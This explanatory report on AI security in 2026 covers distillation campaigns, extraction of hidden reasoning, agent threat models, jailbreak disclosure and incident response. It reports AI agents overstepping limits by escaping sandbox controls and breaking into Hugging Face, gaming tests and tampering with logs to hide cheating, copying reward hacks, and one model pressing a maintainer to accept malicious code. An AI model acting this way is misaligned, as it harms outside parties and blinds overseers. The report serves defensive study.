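Early in 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In September, it described larger campaigns (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI disclosed a campaign against its own models, as Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

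| Accused company | Period | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax | Disclosed in February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 on the busiest day |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one operation |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one operation |
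| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not stated |
| Moonshot AI, for a "core cluster" of the activity against OpenAI | July | 16,000 prompts in two days | 4,000 in those two days; 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July |

The counts depend on when and how a developer measures them. In June, Anthropic had told US senators that Alibaba made nearly 29 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 accounts between April and June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. The totals also include activity other than collecting answers to train on. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and that Moonshot had presented Claude's replies to its customers as Kimi's. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

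The companies making these accusations compete with the ones they accuse, and Anthropic also cites the campaigns in support of export controls on chips. Anthropic described the kinds of evidence behind its February accusations, including internet addresses, shared payment methods and account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for naming Moonshot. Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, support the general accusation in a joint advisory of September 2026, but outsiders can't check most of the figures.

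It is even less clear how much the copying helped. Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, says the result depends partly on how many answers the copier obtains and how much computing power it has for training. Anthropic reports significant gains in its own experiments from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. But Interconnects' *The distillation panic* argues that modern training has many stages, which make it hard to isolate the effect of one outside model. Researchers could train otherwise identical models on different numbers of answers from a stronger model and compare them with one trained on none. Publishing the results would show whether stopping a campaign halfway prevents most of the harm.

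### How copiers obtain hidden reasoning

Leading models write out intermediate reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. A student model trained on this text can learn the steps as well as the result. Developers usually hide the full trace and show the user a summary, but the model may need the trace again later in the conversation. Anthropic's system therefore returns a coded reference, which the customer's software sends back with the next message.

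According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek exploited this arrangement by saving the reference, starting a new conversation and getting Claude to turn the reference back into the full reasoning. The campaign against OpenAI used a similar trick with encrypted reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that the model could read the hidden text, so the operators got it to repeat the text without breaking the encryption or entering a database. Another company, which Anthropic doesn't name, tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, then used the successful ones in a larger campaign. This adaptive attack was much like those on prompt-injection defences.

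OpenAI has since fixed the flaw that let users move reasoning between conversations. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes further protections, and O'Shei (2026) summarises the results in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. In an internal test, the success rate for extracting reasoning from earlier prompts fell from 54.0 per cent with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra. If both rates held in practice, a campaign making 3 million attempts a day would still collect about 6,000 traces a day, down from 1.6 million.

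Protecting a model by hiding its reasoning also disadvantages honest customers. O'Shei argues that people who run agents pay for the reasoning and need to see it, because it is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following orders. A summary may be enough for some of them while still making the model harder to copy. In OpenAI's experiment on coding and defensive security tasks, student models trained on summaries did worse than those trained on exact traces. Researchers could test whether the same summaries let a supervisor notice a misbehaving agent in time.

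### Why honest use and copying look alike

Per-account usage limits don't work well against someone who copies a model through thousands of accounts. On its busiest day, Alibaba's campaign averaged at most about 860 exchanges per account, which one programmer could reach with a coding agent that makes a separate request for every step. In the campaign against OpenAI, 4,000 users sent an average of four prompts each over two days, and any limit low enough to stop them would make the product useless.

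Individual prompts seldom reveal that someone is copying a model. In Anthropic's example, many customers might ask a model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. The request becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times. Resellers make this pattern harder to detect by mixing the copier's requests with those of ordinary customers, and one network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

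Even an accurate detector would flag many honest customers. If 1,000 of a million accounts belong to people copying a model's abilities, and a detector catches 95 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the others, it would flag 950 copiers and 9,990 honest customers. Anthropic therefore looks for links between accounts, tries to trace them to one organisation, and can demand proof of identity. These checks are less useful when a copier uses access keys stolen from a real company.

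Some copying leaves nothing unusual to detect. According to Anthropic, SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought records of conversations from firms that had sold people access to Claude. The questions came from ordinary users, and the copying happened after they had received their answers.

A developer can also watermark its model's outputs by slightly changing how often the model chooses certain words. A student model trained on enough of this text may pick up the same pattern, which the developer can then test for in a suspected copy. But *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) points out that most such watermarks give false alarms often enough for a copier to plausibly deny the accusation. An innocent developer's model might also pick up the pattern from watermarked text on the public web. And a watermark provides evidence only after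 the copying has happened.

A more ambitious approach is to make a model's answers less useful for training a copy. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* proposes having a second model rewrite the reasoning so that it keeps its meaning but teaches a student model less. Other methods change how the original model chooses each token for the same purpose. Copiers can respond by having another model rewrite the text, so researchers should test these methods against copiers who know about them and check whether honest users get worse explanations.

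If one developer strengthens its defences, copiers can turn to another. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to copy the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Fable model after the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

### Insiders

An insider can steal secrets without breaking into a computer. On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the US Justice Department's allegations against an engineer who had joined the company in July 2025. Prosecutors say that cameras showed him near the room, which he was not authorised to enter, and that security staff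 later found a similar device in a bag with his wallet. Police arrested him on 9 October. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that officials believe the aim was to record sensitive conversations about the company's technology. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed him and saw no sign that anyone had accessed weights. He has pleaded not guilty, and the court has not decided the case.

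RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with the techniques and design knowledge that make models better. Some of these ideas fit into a short conversation or onto one screen, so limiting data transfers can't protect them. An enclave for model weights wouldn't stop someone from recording a meeting, for example. The report identifies 44 ways to steal such knowledge and proposes a separate set of five security levels for it.

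## What new threats arise when AI systems act on their own?

Companies now give AI agents access similar to a human insider's, but agents can run day and night in many copies. An attacker who takes control of one immediately has a skilled operator inside the company. Agents can also attack the computers around them without being told to, as OpenAI discovered in July 2026.

### What tools, memory and permissions add

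*Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025) recommends analysing the connections between an agent's parts as well as the parts themselves. An agent's tools give hostile text a way in and its permissions limit the damage, as with the email assistant.

An agent that can run code may install an attacker's program. Memory makes an attack last longer. If an agent saves a note containing an attacker's instructions on Monday, the note can affect a different task on Friday, even after the page it came from is gone.

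Agents also undermine some old security assumptions. Nichols and colleagues point out that many systems rely on a person to make critical decisions, on users who behave in familiar ways, and on accurate logs. An agent can act without a person, has no settled routine, and may write a log that doesn't match its actions. It also makes internal and external activity harder to separate, because it may read public web pages while working on confidential files.

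Governments have begun to issue advice. In May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced guidance it wrote with the NSA and agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) sorts the risks into five classes: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability.

### Part insider, part outsider

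Companies usually give outsiders very little access and use automatic controls to handle large numbers of them. They give employees more access, but there are few enough employees that managers can vet them and investigate odd behaviour individually. Gekker and colleagues argue that AI agents combine the difficult features of both groups, because they have an employee's access and can operate on an outsider's scale. Managers can't interview a thousand copies of an agent that each run for ten minutes, and the threat of dismissal or prison doesn't deter agents.

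A hijacked agent may also be harder to notice than ordinary malicious software. Intruders often have to send instructions to their software over the network, where defenders can detect the traffic, but an agent may be able to choose its next steps without any contact with the attacker. However, it can't plug in a USB stick, follow someone through a locked door or read a password in a notebook unless a person helps.

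### A threat model for a coding agent

Suppose a software company has an agent that can read and change the company's code, install packages, run tests and release new versions to its servers. The agent also keeps notes between tasks. The company wants to protect its code, passwords and the customer data on the servers. The table compares three attackers, drawing on the types that Gekker and colleagues distinguish.

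| | Outside criminal | Human insider | Another AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Steal passwords or customer data, or add malicious code to a release | Steal or sabotage code while the agent appears responsible | Finish its own task, or serve whoever has hijacked it |
| Knowledge | Public code and published attack methods | The agent's instructions, the review process and the location of valuable data | General hacking skill, plus anything in its prompt, memory and shared files |
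| Way in | A bug report, web page or package that the agent reads | An ordinary request, or a change to the agent's settings | A message, a shared file or code that the agent reuses |
| Main limit | Has no account | Can do only so much alone, and risks punishment | Has no physical presence, and starts with only the access its tools provide |

The three attackers can cause the same event. If the agent sends a password to an unknown server, a criminal may have hidden an instruction in a bug report, an employee may have asked the agent to do it, or another agent may have suggested it as a shortcut. A filter for hostile text helps mainly against the criminal. A rule that stops the agent from contacting unknown servers helps against all three, so it is the better first defense.

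An AI system can attack without a grudge or a plan to profit. Gekker and colleagues cite experiments by Irregular in which agents doing harmless tasks exploited weaknesses and disabled defences when they met obstacles. Nobody had asked for an attack, and instructions to be creative and finish the job could be enough to cause one.

### How OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI published a longer technical report in August. Outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, checked the report's main findings.

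OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model. OpenAI never meant to release the research model, which did most of the damage. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off safeguards that normally block such work. It ran the agents in an environment without direct internet access.

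The agents tried to cheat on the test. It included 198 tasks that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Agents that got stuck left notes for one another in an internal service they shared. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed in their notes. The agents got around the controls separating them from the internet and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers.

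Between 11 and 13 July, agents took over parts of Hugging Face's production systems. They ran code on 41 of the units that process data sets, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and some internal data. They had already gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also used a few accounts belonging to other companies' customers. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data or products.

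OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that staff traced the alarm to ExploitGym but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of the shared service. Staff took the service offline and made repairs, and testing resumed two days later. By 8 July, the agents had a new way to exchange notes. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July, 23 days after the June alarm.

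The alarms therefore came early enough, but OpenAI had no rule requiring someone to stop the test, and the leaders responsible for incidents didn't know how significant the agents' messages were.

OpenAI then stopped the evaluation, locked away the research model's weights and ended all training and use of the model. The company is now restricting network access across its research systems and putting two independent layers of network controls around risky work. It is also extending a monitoring program that examines agents' written reasoning and actions and alerts staff. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company said its first emergency controls came "at the cost of research velocity" but gave no figure for the slowdown.

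According to OpenAI, the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. But after the incident OpenAI knew what to look for, so this is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch an unfamiliar kind of attack. In a preliminary experiment, the instructions and software used in OpenAI's finished products made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during ExploitGym. Customers therefore probably face a smaller risk than the incident alone suggests, but these safeguards don't protect a laboratory that has to switch them off for testing.

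Training was part of the cause, because some agents had earned rewards for answers they got by breaking into parts of their training environment. This behaviour became more common as training continued. Other companies may face the same problem. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a real attack during a test, pressing the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

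### What a permission framework contains

A permission framework sets out what an agent may do, on whose behalf, and which actions need approval. For example, if a programmer asks the company's coding agent to fix a bug on the payment page, the framework determines which changes the agent may make and which need approval. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked such frameworks third in importance among their research needs.

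Under the principle of least privilege, the agent gets only the access it needs for that task. It can read the payment code and run tests, but it can't open customer records or release the finished fix. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes a companion report on agents, which recommends adjusting this access as the task changes. The companion report cites Anthropic's advice to isolate both an agent's files and its network connection, because a hijacked agent could use either one to escape the restrictions on the other.

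Per-task limits can also cap how many commands an agent runs, how many other agents it starts and how much data it sends. Gekker and colleagues want researchers to develop formal verification, which mathematically proves that software always enforces a stated limit. However, a proof covers only the routes its designers describe, and OpenAI's agents exchanged notes through a service they had permission to use.

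The agent also needs its own identity, separate from the programmer's. Its credential should name the agent, the person who authorised it and the task, and should expire when the task ends. A thief could then do very little with the credential, and only briefly. OpenAI's agents had shared one credential for the internal service, and OpenAI stopped using that credential for new work in early July.

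Some actions should wait for a person's approval. Singapore's government framework lists four triggers for approval: high stakes, irreversible effects, unusual behaviour, and limits chosen by the user. Releasing the payment fix would count as high stakes. An agent can also have different rules for different actions. OpenAI's browsing agent Operator asked users to confirm actions with real consequences, required them to watch while it used sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks.

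Audit records let investigators reconstruct the agent's commands, their results and the authority behind them. The agent must not be able to alter these records. During the ExploitGym tests, some agents tried to hide their cheating by tampering with their logs, but OpenAI's monitors read copies that the agents hadn't changed. The records also need protection because they can contain passwords and private messages.

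### What these permissions cost, and what nobody has tested

The clearest drawback of requiring human approval is the attention it takes. If agents request approval 200 times a day and each decision takes 30 seconds, the decisions take one person an hour and 40 minutes a day. People who see so many requests may start approving them without reading. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, in their advice to US officials, both identified this "approval fatigue" as a core weakness. Anthropic's data on its own users are more encouraging. Experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupted their agents more often.

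Having a second agent review the first could save a company time but may add little protection. If two human reviewers each miss one harmful change in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. Two copies of the same model may miss the same changes, in which case one in ten would still get through. The same hostile text could also fool both copies. Gekker and colleagues therefore advise against relying mainly on agents to review one another. Anderson recommends that companies using a model as a monitor choose one from a different family than the agent it reviews.

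Another way to reduce delays is to let an agent take tentative steps while it waits for approval, then undo them if approval is denied. This could work for changes to a test copy of the code, but not for actions that can't be undone, such as sending a password outside the company.

Developers and governments broadly agree on these principles, but there is little evidence that they work. The *Singapore Consensus* calls its findings exploratory and mainly describes what organisations recommend or have built. Gekker and colleagues ask for trial systems in difficult settings, such as payments made by agents, and for a catalogue of the ways permissions fail in practice. One of these researchers co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents, so independent tests would be especially valuable.

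Researchers could start by hiding known harmful requests among ordinary ones and counting how many reviewers catch at 20, 100 and 500 requests a day. They could also tighten an agent's permissions in stages and record how many legitimate tasks it fails to finish. The CaMeL paper reports this kind of task data for a system that separates planning from untrusted text, but companies choosing ordinary permission settings have little comparable evidence.

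### How compromises and bad habits spread

Agents that are safe individually may be unsafe as a group. Anderson gives the example of a hacking group that split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each agent saw too little of the campaign to recognise it as an attack.

An attack on one agent can spread to others through a message, a shared file or a delegated task. The *Singapore Consensus* cites tests in which Microsoft found some attacks that could spread like worms and others that passed unnoticed through a chain of agents. Limiting how far an agent can delegate work and giving each agent its own memory should slow this spread.

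Bad habits can spread among AI agents without any hostile message. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each new round. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Agents that wrote such code anyway were counted as cheating.

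The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna, which was the model for about four-fifths of the agents. These results come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
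| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Rejecting bad work is not enough to stop cheats from spreading if other agents can still read it. Cheats may spread because agents treat an "accepted" label as permission, because the cheat shows them a method that works, or both. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and suggests studying whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared record would stop the spread.

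Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. This gap may overstate the neighbours' influence, because agents given a problem that is easy to cheat on are more likely both to cheat and to have neighbours who do. On a second problem, no agent copied the planted cheat in any of 3,055 cases. The experiments that changed only the label give firmer evidence of cause and effect.

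Warnings reduced cheating if they came early. In the networks, cheating reached 30 per cent after three rounds when honest agents stayed silent and 12 per cent when they posted warnings. In a separate experiment, 20 per cent of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent did so if the cheat had already been accepted in the record.

Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, whom Vaid cites, found that the earlier Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A model's resistance to copying cheats may therefore depend on the version or the task.

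Similar behaviour has appeared in a less artificial setting. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs. One found a flaw in the checking program that allowed false proofs to be accepted. The system automatically saved every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents found the false ones and learned to exploit the flaw.

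It is less clear how much the agents influenced one another in the Hugging Face incident. Some agents justified continuing the attack by writing that their peers were doing it. But Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat.

Vaid's experiments also don't show how well a deliberate attack would spread. Agents might copy an instruction to steal a password less than they copied the cheat, because the cheat helped them pass a test and the instruction usually wouldn't help with their task. Agents that break a rule about test code might also still refuse to harm anyone. Anderson cites Papadopoulos and colleagues, who found that the spread of harmful ideas between agents is currently easy to reduce.

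Vaid's planted cheater never adapted, but a real attacker could keep changing the message until other agents copied the cheat. How a cheat was presented made a large difference in one experiment, where agents copied 48 of 84 cheats written by other agents but only 11 of 84 written by the experimenters. Researchers could repeat the network experiment with a harmless but forbidden action that doesn't help the agents, such as sending a dummy password to a test server. They could let an attacking model revise its message after each round and compare how far the action spreads with and without separate identities, memories and permissions.

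## How should a newly found weakness be reported and repaired?

Security researchers have spent about three decades developing coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a weakness reports it privately to those who can fix it before making it public. This process works for some weaknesses in AI products, but it was designed for software that has numbered versions and can be patched.

### A weakness that fits the routine

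GitLab, which programmers use to store code and discuss problems with it, once had a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to read a private discussion. Coordinated disclosure of such a flaw normally takes four steps.

1. The finder tells the company privately, with enough detail to repeat the attack.
2. The company confirms the flaw, judges how serious it is and prepares a fix, while both sides keep the details secret.
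3. An authorised organisation gives the flaw a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same flaw.
4. The company releases the fix and publishes the CVE record. If the company doesn't respond, the finder can ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC for help, or publish after a deadline.

The GitLab flaw has the identifier CVE-2024-3303. Its record, copied in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, lists the affected versions, so a customer running version 17.8.1 can see that 17.8.2 fixes the flaw.

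From January 2027, Anthropic will give other companies 30 days instead of 90 to fix serious flaws it finds in their software, and 45 days for other flaws, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). If attackers are already using a flaw, the deadline remains seven days. Anthropic is shortening the deadlines because a flaw that one AI model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, so it no longer assumes that nobody else is likely to find the same flaw within three months.

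### Why a jailbreak doesn't fit

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that makes chatbots from four companies write malware. The researcher wants to report it responsibly but has trouble at almost every step.

A report of a weakness may have no clear model version to name, because a company can change a model on its own servers without telling anyone. After such a change, outsiders can't repeat the old result. Customers also have no update to install, so a CVE record would give them nothing to do. OpenAI (2025) generally doesn't assign CVE numbers to weaknesses on its own servers.

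It can also be unclear who should repair a weakness. People can use Claude through Anthropic's website, through a direct connection for programmers, or inside another company's product, and the weakness may exist in only one of these. In *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), developers said they need to know the model, the version and how the person accessed it. Most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name.

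Results also vary between runs. If the jailbreak works one time in ten and a company's staff try it five times, there is a 59 per cent chance that it will fail every time. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, and found five that gave poor reproducibility as a reason for rejecting reports. A useful report would therefore give the number of attempts as well as successes.

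Finally, the companies may not agree that the jailbreak is a flaw. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person who wears sunglasses to confuse a facial recognition system, which could count as an attack or as ordinary behaviour. Of the 11 policies in Piao and colleagues' sample that addressed jailbreaking, only three accepted reports of it, compared with 10 of 14 for prompt injection and 9 of 10 for model extraction. Google excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely.

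NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* defends leaving most model weaknesses off the CVE list. NVIDIA argues that a CVE number should help users find and fix a specific problem, and that recording yet another model as open to jailbreaks wouldn't do that. It makes an exception for deliberately poisoned models, because users can identify the bad file and stop using it. The argument is reasonable for the CVE list, and the GitLab flaw fits it, since GitLab could repair the application around the model. But the researcher still has no common way to tell four companies about the same jailbreak.

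### Three proposed reforms

In 2025, Longpre and colleagues proposed standard flaw reports, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a way to reach every affected developer. In 2026, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and built their own, FLARE-AI, after consulting 49 experts.

One existing reporting form has 53 fields and another has seven. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. FLARE-AI requires six answers and allows up to 30. Its first questions cover whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. It directs reports about such material to the proper authorities, because possessing the evidence can be a crime.

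The researcher can then send one machine-readable report to several developers, coordinators and public databases at once. At present, developers rarely pass reports on to competitors whose models may have the same weakness. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a similar idea, in which a coordination centre labels each report and organisations subscribe to the labels that concern them. Meta, for example, could receive every report about its Llama 3.3 model.

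Legal protection is usually a safe harbour, a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Piao and colleagues found such a clause in 67 per cent of the disclosure policies that mentioned AI and 18 per cent of those that didn't. However, 36 per cent of the companies had no public channel for reports. A promise also binds only the company that makes it, so the researcher with the jailbreak would need four promises with compatible rules.

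Longpre and colleagues improved FLARE-AI after security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found. They have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs.

### Would easier reporting do harm?

Easier reporting could overwhelm the people who read the reports. This is already happening with ordinary software, because AI can find flaws faster than people can fix them. At a CVE Program (2026) forum in July 2026, participants complained of duplicates, false alarms and long machine-written reports, and said the workload was hard to sustain. Of 37,966 findings that Anthropic reported, only 217 had been marked as fixed by November and 1,654 as duplicates, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

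Many of the people overloaded with reports maintain free software with little money or staff, but the companies that build leading AI models can afford to hire more reviewers. A program could also rerun each reported prompt and set aside those that never work. Duplicates are harder, because attackers can word one jailbreak in thousands of ways. Developers would need to group reports by technique and have a person check the doubtful cases.

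Reports could also help attackers. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would be an attractive target, so FLARE-AI stores no reports by default. But every recipient still has a copy, so a report sent to dozens of organisations could leak from any of them. One compromise would be to send the full prompt only to developers whose models it affects, and a general description to everyone else.

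Keeping a jailbreak secret indefinitely isn't safe, since somebody else may find it. But publication is harder to time than for an ordinary software flaw, because there may never be a complete fix. A sensible rule might be to publish the general technique after a fixed period but withhold specific prompts while they still work against widely used models.

### What had changed by late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic can now assign CVE numbers to flaws in their own software. Callahan reports that Anthropic gained this authority on 28 July 2026. But OpenAI's CVE policy excludes jailbreaks, and the company asks people to report them through separate channels.

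The CVE programme has begun to deal with AI products. In October 2025, the CVE Board (2025) discussed draft guidance on when weaknesses such as prompt injection should receive a CVE number. The working group that wrote the draft believed that most problems arise in the applications built around models.

A newer CVE Program trial, the *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, lets leading AI companies assign CVE numbers to flaws that their models find in other people's products. A person must validate each finding, and the trial will run for six months before a review. In August 2026, the CVE Board (2026) asked a small group to examine how the trial should handle duplicates and credit.

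Governments have taken similar steps. In August, NIST asked for ideas on modernising the US National Vulnerability Database (Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*). The US government is also setting up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. Experts told Geller that its promises were overblown but that it could help organisations decide what to patch first (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026). In Europe, the AI Act requires reports of incidents involving high-risk AI systems.

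Most of the changes made in 2026 deal with using AI to find flaws in ordinary software. They would do little to help a researcher whose jailbreak works on four companies' models. FLARE-AI comes closer to meeting that researcher's needs, and several developers and coordinators have agreed to connect to it.

### Comparing the possible repairs

Musser and colleagues expected developers to leave some AI systems online with known weaknesses, because a complete repair may be expensive or impossible. A developer can combine quick measures that limit the damage with slower ones that change the model. The speeds in the table are rough estimates for a model that runs on the developer's own servers.

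| Repair | Speed | What it covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an account | Minutes | One user or group | Until the attacker opens another account |
| Add a filter | Hours or days | Attacks that resemble known examples | Until attackers find wording it misses |
| Change permissions | Hours or days | Any attack that needs the removed permission | As long as the restriction stays in place |
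| Roll back to an earlier model | Hours, if the old model is ready to run | Weaknesses that the latest update introduced | Until the next update; older weaknesses may return |
| Retrain | Weeks or months | The kinds of attack included in training | Uncertain; a later version may lose the improvement |
| Remove a learned behaviour | Days to months; still experimental | The chosen behaviour, if the method works | Uncertain; further training may bring it back |

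When the danger comes from an agent's actions, changing its permissions best combines speed and durability. But the customer loses a useful feature, and it doesn't help when the harm is in the text itself, as with the jailbreak that produces malicious software. In that case, the developer would probably add a filter first, then include the technique in the next round of training.

Musser and colleagues warn that retraining can also make a model worse at ordinary tasks. Removing a learned behaviour means adjusting the weights to suppress one ability or habit without retraining the whole model. This is the natural repair for a backdoor, but some backdoors have survived additional safety training.

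A developer can't apply any of these repairs to copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. It can only publish a better version and ask users to switch.

### Can a developer block a new jailbreak after seeing it once?

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a filter could learn from very few examples. They used six jailbreaking techniques, such as leading a conversation gradually towards a forbidden subject or writing the request in a cipher. After observing a successful attack, they had a language model write similar attacks aimed at other harmful requests, up to 1,000 for each technique. They then compared five ways of using these examples to protect three models, including GPT-4o.

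The best method was to further train a small prompt-screening model on the examples. After training on just one attack of each kind, the screening model reduced the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by an average of 99.6 per cent. Peng and colleagues also tested it on altered versions, such as attacks that used Morse code instead of a simple letter cipher, and it cut their success rate by 93.6 per cent.

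Training the screening model on the machine-written examples as well as the observed attacks cut the success rate across original and altered attacks from about 12 per cent to 1.3 per cent. The model blocked only slightly more harmless prompts than before, but the true increase may be larger, because it had also trained on harmless prompts from the same collection as those used in the test.

The altered attacks were fixed in advance, so no attacker studied the new filter and tried again. Nasr and colleagues later attacked other detectors this way and usually succeeded. They didn't test Peng and colleagues' method, but it relies on the same kind of filter and would probably do worse against a persistent attacker than it did in the original tests. Researchers could test it over many rounds, with the attacker adapting to each update, and measure how long each repair takes and how many attacks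 succeed in the meantime.

Rapid response also depends on noticing the first successful attack. It suits cases where an attacker needs many conversations to do serious harm, because the developer has time to react, but the repair comes too late if one answer is enough to cause a disaster.

### What an incident response playbook must settle

A playbook sets out who does what when an attack happens. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked playbooks third among their priorities for cost-effectiveness and asked for versions suited to AI supply chains. The Hugging Face break-in is a good reason to write them, since OpenAI's staff had early alarms but no rule for stopping the test.

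For every shift, the playbook should name a person on duty who may shut off a model without waiting for senior managers, and it should state what evidence is enough to justify a shutdown. Since a shutdown can harm customers who depend on the model, that person also needs smaller options, such as disabling its tools, restricting it to trusted users or switching to an earlier version. A company that rents its model from a developer can usually shut off only its own product, so it should decide beforehand how its staff would work without it.

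Staff also need to decide when to freeze fine-tuning. Reasonable triggers include signs of poisoned data, a stolen account with access to training, or customers using fine-tuning to remove a model's safeguards. The freeze should cover any automatic learning from users, because further training could spread the poison to new versions and make the cause harder to find. Before changing anything, staff should save the current weights, the recent training data and the logs. The playbook should also specify who can lift the freeze and what tests the model must pass first.

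The list of people to tell should include customers who built products on the model, anyone whose data leaked, the relevant authorities, and other developers whose models may have the same weakness. Staff need contact details for each and a way to communicate that doesn't depend on the affected systems, since an intruder or a misbehaving agent may be reading internal messages. A company can find many of the gaps in its plan by rehearsing it, for example with an invented case in which a popular agent starts leaking passwords on a public holiday.

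### What investigators still can't establish

After an attack on an agent, investigators need to know what the model read and did. This requires a record of the model version, its standing instructions, the documents it retrieved, its tool calls and the settings that control random choices. Even with all of this, replaying the events may give a different result, and privacy is a reason not to keep everything.

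Researchers could find out which records matter most by staging known attacks on test agents and giving investigators logs with different amounts of detail. They could measure how often the investigators identified the true cause. A harder problem is to trace a model's behaviour back to particular training documents and decide whether someone planted them or the model learned the behaviour by accident.

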